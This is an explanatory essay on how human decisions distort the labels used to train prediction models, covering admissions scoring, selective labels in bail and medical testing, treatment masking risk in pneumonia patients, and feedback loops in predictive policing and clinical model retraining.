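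The −0.67 means that with no added bias, the model favoured the female versions. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something related to gender that mattered to admissions officers, so the model used gender as a substitute. They suggest this could also explain why a hiring model at Amazon penalised CVs containing words such as "women's", which people usually blame on biased past decisions.

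They propose limiting what the model can see. With the admissions staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and the strength of references, and used language models to score every application on them. A model trained on these measures showed almost no gap between male and female versions. It also selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of bias.

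Removing names, pronouns and other explicit clues had worked less well, because a model could still predict gender from the edited applications with an AUROC of 0.81. Averaging the scores of the male and female versions did not solve the problem either, because it removed the original model's tilt towards women, which did not come from the true scores, and so penalised qualified women.

The embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the true scores less accurately. A developer with only the biased scores would probably have chosen the wrong model.

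The repair assumes that the rubric includes nearly everything that legitimately matters and little that merely indicates gender. That assumption was easier to meet here because the officers who helped write the rubric worked for the programme whose scores were treated as the truth. The added bias was also easier to correct because it depended only on gender and not on anything in the application. If evaluators instead undervalued public service, and women did more of it, the rubric model could learn to give public service too little weight. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a rubric takes considerable time and expertise to write. A rubric also can't show whether the officers' idea of a good applicant predicts who will do well on the course.

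### Biased labels and thin data

When a model does badly for one group, people often suggest collecting more data about that group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the damage from too little data with that from biased labels. It uses seven public datasets, two of them medical images, and tests one dataset with two groupings.

To simulate a shortage of data on the disadvantaged group, they removed some or all of that group from the training set. To simulate biased labels, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test sets unchanged and measured the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model recognised a positive case in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. The last column shows how well a model could identify the group from the other inputs.

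| Prediction task and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Group removed from training | 20% of its positives changed | All its positives changed | AUROC for identifying the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Community crime rates, non-White | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
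| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Credit risk, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, non-White people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

In every row, changing a fifth of the group's positive labels left at least as large a gap as removing the group did. Several of these differences are within the variation between training runs, but the effect of changing all the labels is clear in most rows. In these datasets, the inputs seem to predict the outcome in a similar way for both groups, so a model can learn much of what it needs from the advantaged group. This would not hold where that relationship differs between groups.

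Biased labels did the most damage where a model could easily tell who belonged to the group. A model that can't tell tends to underrate everyone, which narrows the gap between groups without improving its predictions. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed this by removing the inputs most closely related to group membership, after which biased labels had less effect on the gap.

They also conclude that with 20% of the labels changed, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak, because leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but mostly by less than the variation between runs. The safer conclusion is that adding more people from a group helps little if their labels have the same bias.

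The original labels were already flawed. COMPAS, for example, uses rearrest, so even an unaltered test set counts someone who reoffended but was not rearrested as someone who did not reoffend. The experiments measure the harm from bias that Ceccon and colleagues added, but not how much bias the labels already contained.

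## Outcomes recorded only when someone acts, or changed by the action

Human decisions affect even labels that record an outcome directly, such as a positive test, a missed court date or a death, though these look safer than spending or rearrest. The outcome may be recorded only if someone acts, or the action may change it.

### Untested patients counted as healthy

Developers who use test results as labels often mark untested patients negative, because a model trained only on tested patients may not work for the much larger number who were not tested. Definitions of sepsis that require a test, such as Sepsis-3, also make untested patients negative.

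*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies what happens when staff test some groups more than others. It calls any difference in testing rates disparate censorship, because a missing test hides, or censors, the patient's true state. Undertesting is narrower and means that staff test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship doesn't prove undertesting, since a healthier group may need fewer tests. Undertesting can also occur when testing rates are equal, if one group is sicker.

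Chang and colleagues compared the use of nine common tests in about 338,000 admissions of White patients and 80,000 admissions of Black patients. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a dataset popular in machine learning research that holds records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of the tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not account for how ill the patients were, so the researchers say it raises concern about undertesting but does not prove it.

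They then worked out when undertesting would make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another, assuming the tests themselves are perfect. This depends on how the groups differ.

If both groups have the same range of readings, and the same readings imply the same risk, no gap appears between the groups, even if one is tested much more than the other. The model can't distinguish the groups, so it makes the same mistakes about both. Those mistakes may still be serious, even though they don't put either group at a disadvantage relative to the other.

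If one group tends to have more worrying readings, it matters which group staff undertest. In this invented example, the model sees a patient's readings but not the group:

| | Moderate readings | Worrying readings |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of the disease | 40% | 60% |
| Share of these patients who belong to the high-risk group | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded rate if staff test a quarter of the high-risk group and all of the other | 34% | 24% |
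| Recorded rate if staff test all of the high-risk group and a quarter of the other | 16% | 51% |

If staff undertest the high-risk group, most of the positives among patients with worrying readings go unrecorded, and a model trained on those labels would rank these patients below those with moderate readings. Undertesting the low-risk group makes its recorded rates too low but doesn't change how the patients rank. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this for staff who test everyone above a certain level of risk and a few others at random. In their simulation, undertesting the low-risk group produced an AUROC gap of at most 0.01, even when staff missed nearly all of its cases. The gap grew steadily when staff undertested the high-risk group instead.

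The same readings can also mean different things in different groups. Heart attacks, for example, may cause different symptoms in women and men. Chang and colleagues show that unequal testing need not create a gap here if staff judge each group by the signs that matter in it. Staff can require stronger evidence before testing a woman without necessarily creating a gap, as long as the women they miss are those at lower risk. But if they look for the symptoms typical of men, they will miss some of the women at highest risk. In the simulation, the gap widened as the true risk factors in the two groups became more different.

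Chang and colleagues think real hospitals seldom meet the conditions under which unequal testing is harmless. But their evidence for harm comes from theory and simulated patients, and they acknowledge that real testing decisions may not follow a fixed threshold. They did not measure how much unequal testing harms any model now in use.

### What bail records leave blank

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Courts later record missed court dates and known new offences by released defendants. Misconduct on bail is a selective label because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lending has the same problem, since a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

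An article from the Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, points out that judges may find out when they release the wrong person, but never when they jail someone harmless. The article suggests that this may push judges and lenders towards harshness. Because those mistakes stay hidden, the training data also lacks the cases most useful for correcting a harsh judge.

The simplest remedy can underestimate risk. It assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records, but judges also see things that are not in the records, such as a defendant's manner in court or a relative who has come to offer support. Suppose that 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases the 60 who seem reliable, and 9 of them (15%) miss their court date. If 16 of the other 40 would also have missed theirs, the true rate for the 100 is 25%, but a model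 trained on the released defendants predicts 15% for them all.

Private information of this kind can reverse the effect of prejudice. Suppose two groups of defendants have identical records and an average misconduct risk of 20%. In each group, the half who make a good impression in court have a 10% risk, and the rest have a 30% risk. If judges release everyone in group A but only those who make a good impression in group B, the recorded misconduct rates are 20% for A and 10% for B. A model that can distinguish the groups will predict a lower risk for B because judges treated B more harshly. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this bias reversal and illustrate it with a simulation based on police stops in New York.

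How the developer treats the blanks matters just as much in medicine. Suppose that 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease. Half of each group look ill to a doctor and have a 30% risk, and the others have a 10% risk. Doctors test everyone in group A but only those who look ill in group B:

| Patients in the training data | Recorded rate in A | Recorded rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with untested patients marked healthy | 20% | 15% |
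| Tested patients only | 20% | 30% |

The same testing habits make B look healthier than A in one dataset and sicker in the other. So a developer who knows that doctors undertest B also needs to know how the dataset handles untested patients to predict which way the model will err.

### Using the most lenient judge as a reference

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) used those differences to compare a model with human judges. The method, called contraction, starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released and uses the model to select some of them for jail, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

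Suppose that a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the researcher removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had jailed them:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge, then the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 | 700 |
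| Jailed | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Released defendants who missed court | 110 | 180 | 90 |

With the same number of people in jail, the model's choices lead to 90 missed court dates, compared with 110 for the strict judge's. The researcher did not have to guess anybody's behaviour, because the lenient judge released all 700 people in the final column.

Contraction allows for judges having private information, but it assumes that cases are assigned to judges at random, so that the two sets of defendants are alike even in ways that only a judge in the courtroom could see. If prosecutors steered dangerous defendants away from the lenient judge, the comparison would make the model look better than it is.

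The method also can't show what would happen at release rates above 90%, and it depends on how many cases the lenient judge has heard. The 100 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the final column describes a lenient judge and a model working in sequence. Acting alone, the model might have released some of those 100, and nobody knows what they would have done. The estimate is closer to the model's own performance if the model would have jailed most of them too.

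This matters more if the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous people, because the model then gets credit for the judge's skill. How often a judge rules each way is a poor measure of that skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, which examines the broader research that uses differences between judges, gives an invented example about liability for negligence. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. Their overall rates are 59% and 51%, so they look like similar judges with slightly different standards.

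### How much crime could better predictions prevent?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to a large set of bail decisions. In one simulation, ranking defendants by an algorithm's predictions either reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Those figures depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does. The simulation ranks all defendants afresh, so it releases some people whom judges had jailed and fills in their missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. This assumes that judges' private information would not improve predictions of misconduct made from the records. If judges tended to jail people whose records looked safe but who seemed alarming in court, and were right to, the simulation would underestimate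 the crimes those people would commit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compared lenient judges with strict ones. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could check the algorithm against real outcomes for at least some of the defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed. This check covers defendants near the borderline between release and jail, but not those whom even lenient judges refuse to release.

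A judge may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict, such as whether a crime is violent or whether decisions fall more heavily on one race. An algorithm could seem better than the judge only because its goal was easier. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the goals they measured, but the crime figures still depend on what the authorities detected. The gains are also simulated, and real judges might not follow the algorithm's advice.

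Other researchers want to know the average risk of all defendants in a group, including those in jail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* needs this average to test whether judges treat White and Black defendants of equal risk differently. It starts from a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. If that judge's cases were assigned at random, the misconduct rate among the people released would be almost the same as the rate among all defendants.

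Since real judges jail more people than that, the researchers have to extrapolate. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 16%, 18% and 20% of those released, a straight line gives 22% when everyone is released. The study doesn't model how judges decide or assume that they all rank defendants in the same order, so judges may have private information and use it well or badly. But the result depends on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient real judge. It is also only an average for a group, and a model needs more than that to score individuals.

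Comparing decision-makers doesn't help when they all agree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no outcomes exist for those defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding such cases to the training data with the outcome that the experts' shared decision implies, so that a model can learn what the experts seem to know. This makes sense where the agreement comes from expertise, but the added labels are again derived from human actions, and if the agreement comes from a shared prejudice, the model learns the prejudice.

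### When treatment prevents the outcome

In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The label was whether the patient died. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts that Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

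The likely explanation, according to doctors, was that they knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The records were accurate, and fewer of these patients did die. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

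Caruana and colleagues described the same pattern in 2015 using a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input so people can inspect each one. The dataset covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, according to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019).

A small calculation shows how treatment can reverse a ranking. Suppose that early intensive care halves the risk of death for everyone, and that doctors give it to most patients with asthma but few of the others:

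| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 40% | 30% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 20% | 15% |
| Share who receive it | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded death rate | 22% | 27% |

The recorded rate for asthma patients is 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 40% = 22%. A model that fits the records perfectly will rank them as lower risk than the other patients, although they are in more danger without treatment. A model that predicted the untreated risks, 40% for asthma patients and 30% for the others, would do worse on held-out records, because doctors treated the patients in those records the same way.

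In general, if the untreated risk is u, doctors treat a share t of patients, and treatment removes a fraction e of the risk, the recorded rate is

u(1 − te).

For asthma patients, this is 0.40 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.22. A developer who knows t and e can solve for u. Hospitals usually record who received treatment, which gives t, but e is harder to find.

Comparing treated with untreated patients can give a badly wrong value for e, because doctors, like judges, use private information when they choose whom to treat. Suppose that the 10% of asthma patients whom doctors leave untreated are those who look well at the bedside, and that their risk of death is only 15%. For the average risk without treatment to be 40%, the other 90% must have a risk of about 43% without treatment, which treatment reduces to about 21%. The recorded death rate is then 21% for treated patients and 15% for untreated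 patients, which makes the treatment look harmful.

### Can a developer just correct the asthma effect?

A generalised additive model makes it easy to change one input's effect by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a tool for this by removing the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model. The paper calls this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. With the effect set to zero, the model no longer treats asthma as protective, but it still predicts too low a risk for asthma patients if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

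*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to this kind of repair more fundamentally. The pneumonia model estimated who would die after usual hospital care, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if sent home. On this view, the asthma effect was correct for patients given usual hospital care, and changing its weight by hand doesn't make the rest of the model estimate the risk of sending patients home.

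The objection is strong because people notice only the effects that look absurd. Suppose a certain blood result means twice the risk of death without treatment, but prompts such fast care that the recorded risk is only 30% higher. A doctor inspecting the model would see a dangerous sign with a higher predicted risk and find nothing odd, though the model would greatly understate the danger of sending home a patient with that result. Inspecting the model was still valuable, because it revealed the strange asthma rule that alerted the team to the problem.

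### The prediction a clinician needs

A doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know what will happen without treatment and how much treatment would help. Both are counterfactual predictions, meaning predictions of what would happen under a specified course of action, whether or not anyone takes it. The records contain what happened under the care each patient received.

Tal calls the resulting error target specification bias. It arises when the quantity the labels represent differs from the one decision-makers have in mind. In the pneumonia case, decision-makers wanted the risk of death if all patients received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under unequal care. Tal distinguishes this bias from recording mistakes and inaccurate labels, because it remains even if the hospital counts every death correctly. It also differs from using spending as a proxy for illness,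 because death was already the right kind of outcome for the pneumonia model.

More data from the same hospital would not reveal the error, since doctors there would keep treating asthma patients differently. A standard fairness test that compares error rates between groups would not reveal it either, because the test relies on the same recorded deaths.

Tal argues that matching the labels does not by itself make a model accurate, because a label is only a practical substitute for the quantity of interest. This is his answer to the objection that machine learning only promises to find patterns in the world as it is. He compares the problem with timekeeping. The official second is defined by the behaviour of an undisturbed caesium atom, but no real atom is undisturbed. Scientists who run atomic clocks therefore vary the density of atoms in the clock, estimate how it would tick at zero density,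 and include the uncertainty of that estimate when they state the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers to report the accuracy of medical models similarly, against the counterfactual quantity and with a margin for what they don't know.

On this account, fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Giving asthma patients higher scores would make the model worse at matching recorded deaths but better at estimating who needs care, and beds would go to people in greater danger.

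The comparison with clocks gives less reason to think developers can do this. Physicists have a detailed theory of what disturbs a caesium atom and can change the conditions in a laboratory, but doctors have no equally complete theory of why one patient gets intensive care and another does not. Tal accepts that developers will need medical knowledge to decide which conditions to hold equal, and that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about the choice. He also says that machine learning's methods for reporting this kind of uncertainty are still at an early stage.

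The right prediction depends on the decision. A manager estimating next month's demand for beds needs to know what will happen under usual care, so the original pneumonia labels might work well. Even when the decision is whom to treat, the risk without treatment can mislead on its own. A patient whose risk of death falls from 90% to 88% with treatment is in more danger than one whose risk falls from 40% to 20%, but benefits much less.

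*Interpretable machine learning* describes all the asthma patients in the pneumonia data as having received aggressive care. This may be a simplification, since Tal says only that doctors often sent them to intensive care. But if it is accurate, the records contain no asthma patients who went without aggressive care, and an estimate of their risk without it would have to come from somewhere else, such as a hospital with different practices or medical knowledge about how asthma affects the lungs. Tal notes that doctors could not ethically withhold the extra care to measure that risk.

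## How a model's output returns as its next training labels

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model's scores also influence who receives treatment. The records from then on depend partly on what the model predicted, and developers may later use those records to retrain or test it. This is a feedback loop with four steps:

1. The model scores cases.
2. People act on the scores, for example by treating a patient or patrolling a street.
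3. Their actions, and whatever those actions reveal or prevent, go into the records.
4. Developers retrain or evaluate the model on the new records.

The loop strengthens an error only if a score that is too high leads to extra recorded positives. For example, an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture that counts toward the definition of sepsis. If a high score instead leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, fewer positives are recorded and the next model gives similar patients lower scores. The loop is weaker if staff often ignore the scores, or if many records come from a source the model doesn't influence, such as emergency calls from the public.

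### Two districts and one officer

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn to model a simple case with two districts and one officer. The urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. No ball is added for the other district that day.

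Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A with probability 0.6 and is equally likely to find a crime in either place, so the next new record has a 60% chance of coming from A. After that record, A's expected share is

(60 + 0.6)/101 = 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to every later record, so the expected share stays at 60% however long the patrols continue. In any single run, the share fluctuates before settling at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40. About 19 runs in 20 settle between 50% and 69%. If the urn had started with 6 and 4 records, the average would still be 60%, but the runs would spread much more widely because a few lucky finds in the first weeks would shift the share a lot.

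On average, this loop preserves the original error without enlarging it, as long as the officer chooses districts in proportion to the records. An officer who always went to the district with more records would never visit B, and A's share of the records would climb towards 100%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classification and language modelling, where models that behaved more like random sampling tended to be more stable when their outputs became training data.

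If the crime rates differ, the urn does run away. Suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which for B is 11/21, or 52%. But once B has 60% of the records, its chance of supplying the next one is

0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62%.

This chance is always higher than B's current share, so the share keeps rising. In the long run the officer goes only to B.

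The drift can be slow. Starting from 50 records each, this example typically needs about 150,000 records before B's share reaches two-thirds. The drift is faster if the rates differ more, or if old records drop out so that each new one counts for more. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

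Police also hear about crimes from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight made the error much smaller. The formula for this case puts the first Oakland district's share at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. But it assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

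Their correction discards some of the crimes the officer finds. A discovery in one district is recorded with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If patrols are split 60 to 40 between districts A and B, and every visit has the same chance c of finding a crime, new records arrive from A at a rate of 0.6 × c × 0.4 and from B at 0.4 × c × 0.6. These rates are equal, so the urn moves towards an even split. If the crime rates differ, new records arrive in proportion to them.

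Ensign and colleagues also filtered the input to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold software for choosing patrol areas. In simulation, the algorithm's predictions then fluctuated around the correct shares. But the filter corrects only for how often police visit. If officers record three times as large a share of offences in one district as in the other, the corrected urn will settle at three to one, even if offending is equal.

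### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared Oakland police records of drug crime with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that resembled the city's. Two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, though estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city.

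Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Its patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people. This result came from biased records alone, since the patrols were hypothetical and added no new incidents. To study feedback, they repeated the simulation but added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The predicted crime rate in those places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

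The 20% figure was an assumption. Some readers also objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey estimates being accurate. The reply is fair as a defense of the mechanism, but it doesn't establish how much extra crime real patrols record.

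The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the Oakland study did not involve predictions that police actually used. PredPol's founders later used data from Los Angeles and said that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts on that measure. It doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because analysts who study the same records can create one too.

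### Alerts that create positives

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would have met the definition of sepsis without any alert. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and a full course of antibiotics for 10 other patients whose organs are failing for some reason other than sepsis. Those 10 now meet the definition too. The measured share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%, and the next version of the model learns that patients like these have a higher risk of sepsis.

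Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, study an especially serious case of this: a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the records, and the model learns from it. They use "error amplification" to mean the decline that follows when a model is retrained on labels corrupted by its own mistakes.

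The researchers simulated this feedback with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, using neural networks to predict death within 48 hours. Each year they trained the model on that year's data and tested it on the next year's. They assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a recorded death. The cut-off that maximised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter cut-off wrongly flagged 9%, and the model using it had a better average AUROC after 2002.

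Even a low false positive rate can do a lot of damage when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients die and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, recorded deaths nearly double in the worst case.

Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the wrong labels. One used a stricter cut-off to reduce the false positive rate from 20% to 10%. The other kept the rate at 20% but prevented a random half of the false positives from becoming labels. Both left roughly the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model deteriorated considerably less with the random corrections. The stricter cut-off removes mistakes about borderline patients and leaves those the model was most confident about. The remaining mistakes probably form a clearer pattern for the next model to learn, much as case-dependent noise does more harm than uniform noise.

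Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where staff don't see its scores. Such a trial can't detect error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions.

### Treatments that remove positives

Vaid and colleagues simulated the opposite effect, in which a useful alert prevents the event it predicted. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), preceded a journal version in 2023 and used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the data into ten periods, and in each they changed 5% of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals before retraining the model. The preprint gives these results after one retraining, with the cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths:

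| | Model has no effect on care | Alerts prevent 5% of correctly predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Survivors correctly left unflagged | 44% | 27% |

The prevented deaths may not be the main cause. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, so it relabeled 1% of the patients correctly rated low-risk as deaths. If a tenth of patients die, this changes about four labels per thousand patients, roughly as many as the prevented deaths do. Raising the share of deaths that alerts prevented from 5% to 50% lowered the average share of survivors left unflagged, over all the retrainings, only from 48% to 41%. The average was 60% when the model had no effect on care.

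One model can also spoil the labels for another. In a second experiment by Vaid and colleagues, alerts for acute kidney injury prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. They then trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney alerts worked, the new model's AUROC fell by only 0.03, but its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.23 to 0.16. A hospital can therefore have this problem with the first version of a model if an older model already guides care for a related condition.

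*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that updating a score that already guides interventions can make it miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks no longer match how often the event happens. The predictions can even swing back and forth, with each version matching the records it learned from but not the risk while doctors use it. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk without treatment, treatment halves it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and the recorded risk falls to 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating them and the risk returns to 40%.

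### Evidence from models in use

Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of real data from Zillow, a property website that publishes estimates of house prices. The analysis found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by raising prices that were already too high.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) measured part of the loop at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict patient deterioration on its medical wards. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts using surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the predictions, agreed with 30 and had expected the other 36. They were more likely to take further clinical action when they agreed, so many of the disputed alerts probably had little effect on the records.

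The researchers then simulated retraining. In the simulation most like the hospital, alerts prevented about 10% of the events they correctly predicted. The researchers concluded that each retraining of CHARTwatch would change its AUROC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger effect, even though alerts in their simulation prevented only 5% of predicted deaths.

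Only the response to alerts was observed in the field, since the retraining was simulated. Even the 10% is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without the alert. Colacci and colleagues suggest removing flagged patients who had no event before retraining. This would remove patients whose events were averted, but also the ordinary false alarms, which the model needs to learn from.

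### When harm improves the score

A hospital that keeps checking its model's accuracy after deployment can also get misleading results, even if it never retrains the model. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) warn that a model's effect on its own data can be a major source of bias in such checks.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre used to give the treatment to everyone, but because it has side effects, the centre now reserves it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to it, so the centre is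 withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit.

With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient, the result could look like this:

| | Survival with slow-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 60% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it | 60% | 15% | 0.74 |

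The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. It also widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model becomes better at telling survivors from non-survivors. A centre that monitored only AUROC would conclude the model was working well.

The reverse can happen when doctors use a model to choose high-risk patients for treatment. If the treatment works, fewer of the patients with high scores have the event, and the AUROC may fall because the model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUROC indicate harm, but only for a case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

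Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 30% survival for a group in which only 15% survived. But good calibration after deployment does not show that a model helped patients. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's expected outcome. It either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

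### Stable but wrong

Suppose the centre retrains the radiotherapy model on its new records. The model now predicts 15% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre keeps withholding treatment, and 15% survive. The model is perfectly calibrated again, and further retraining doesn't change its predictions.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its own use produces. For a stable model with parameters θ*, this means that

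average loss of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average loss of θ on D(θ*), for every θ.

Retraining a stable model on this data therefore returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The last condition fails for the model that swung between 40% and 20%, because a slight change in a score near 30% can switch treatment on or off.

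A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible loss once its effect on the data is taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the stable model predicts a 77% chance of heads for one kind of case, and the coin comes up heads 77% of the time. Another model predicts 90% for the same kind of case, and the coin comes up heads 80% of the time. This second model is miscalibrated, but its squared loss is lower because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. So neither stability nor the lowest loss guarantees that a model correctly describes the world apart from its own influence.

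Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, divides the average label for a given kind of case into two parts. One part, s, does not depend on the model, and the other is the current score f multiplied by the strength of the feedback, β. Retraining with squared loss makes the next score equal to s + βf. If β is between −1 and 1, the scores converge to

s/(1 − β).

Suppose that staff would transfer 10% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, if they had no model. They respond more readily to alerts about A, so β is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B:

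| Average score | First model | After one retraining | After two | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Group B | 10% | 12% | 12.4% | 12.5% |

The final scores match the recorded transfer rates exactly. If the groups are equally ill, the whole difference between 20% and 12.5% comes from how staff respond to alerts, but a test on new records would show no error.

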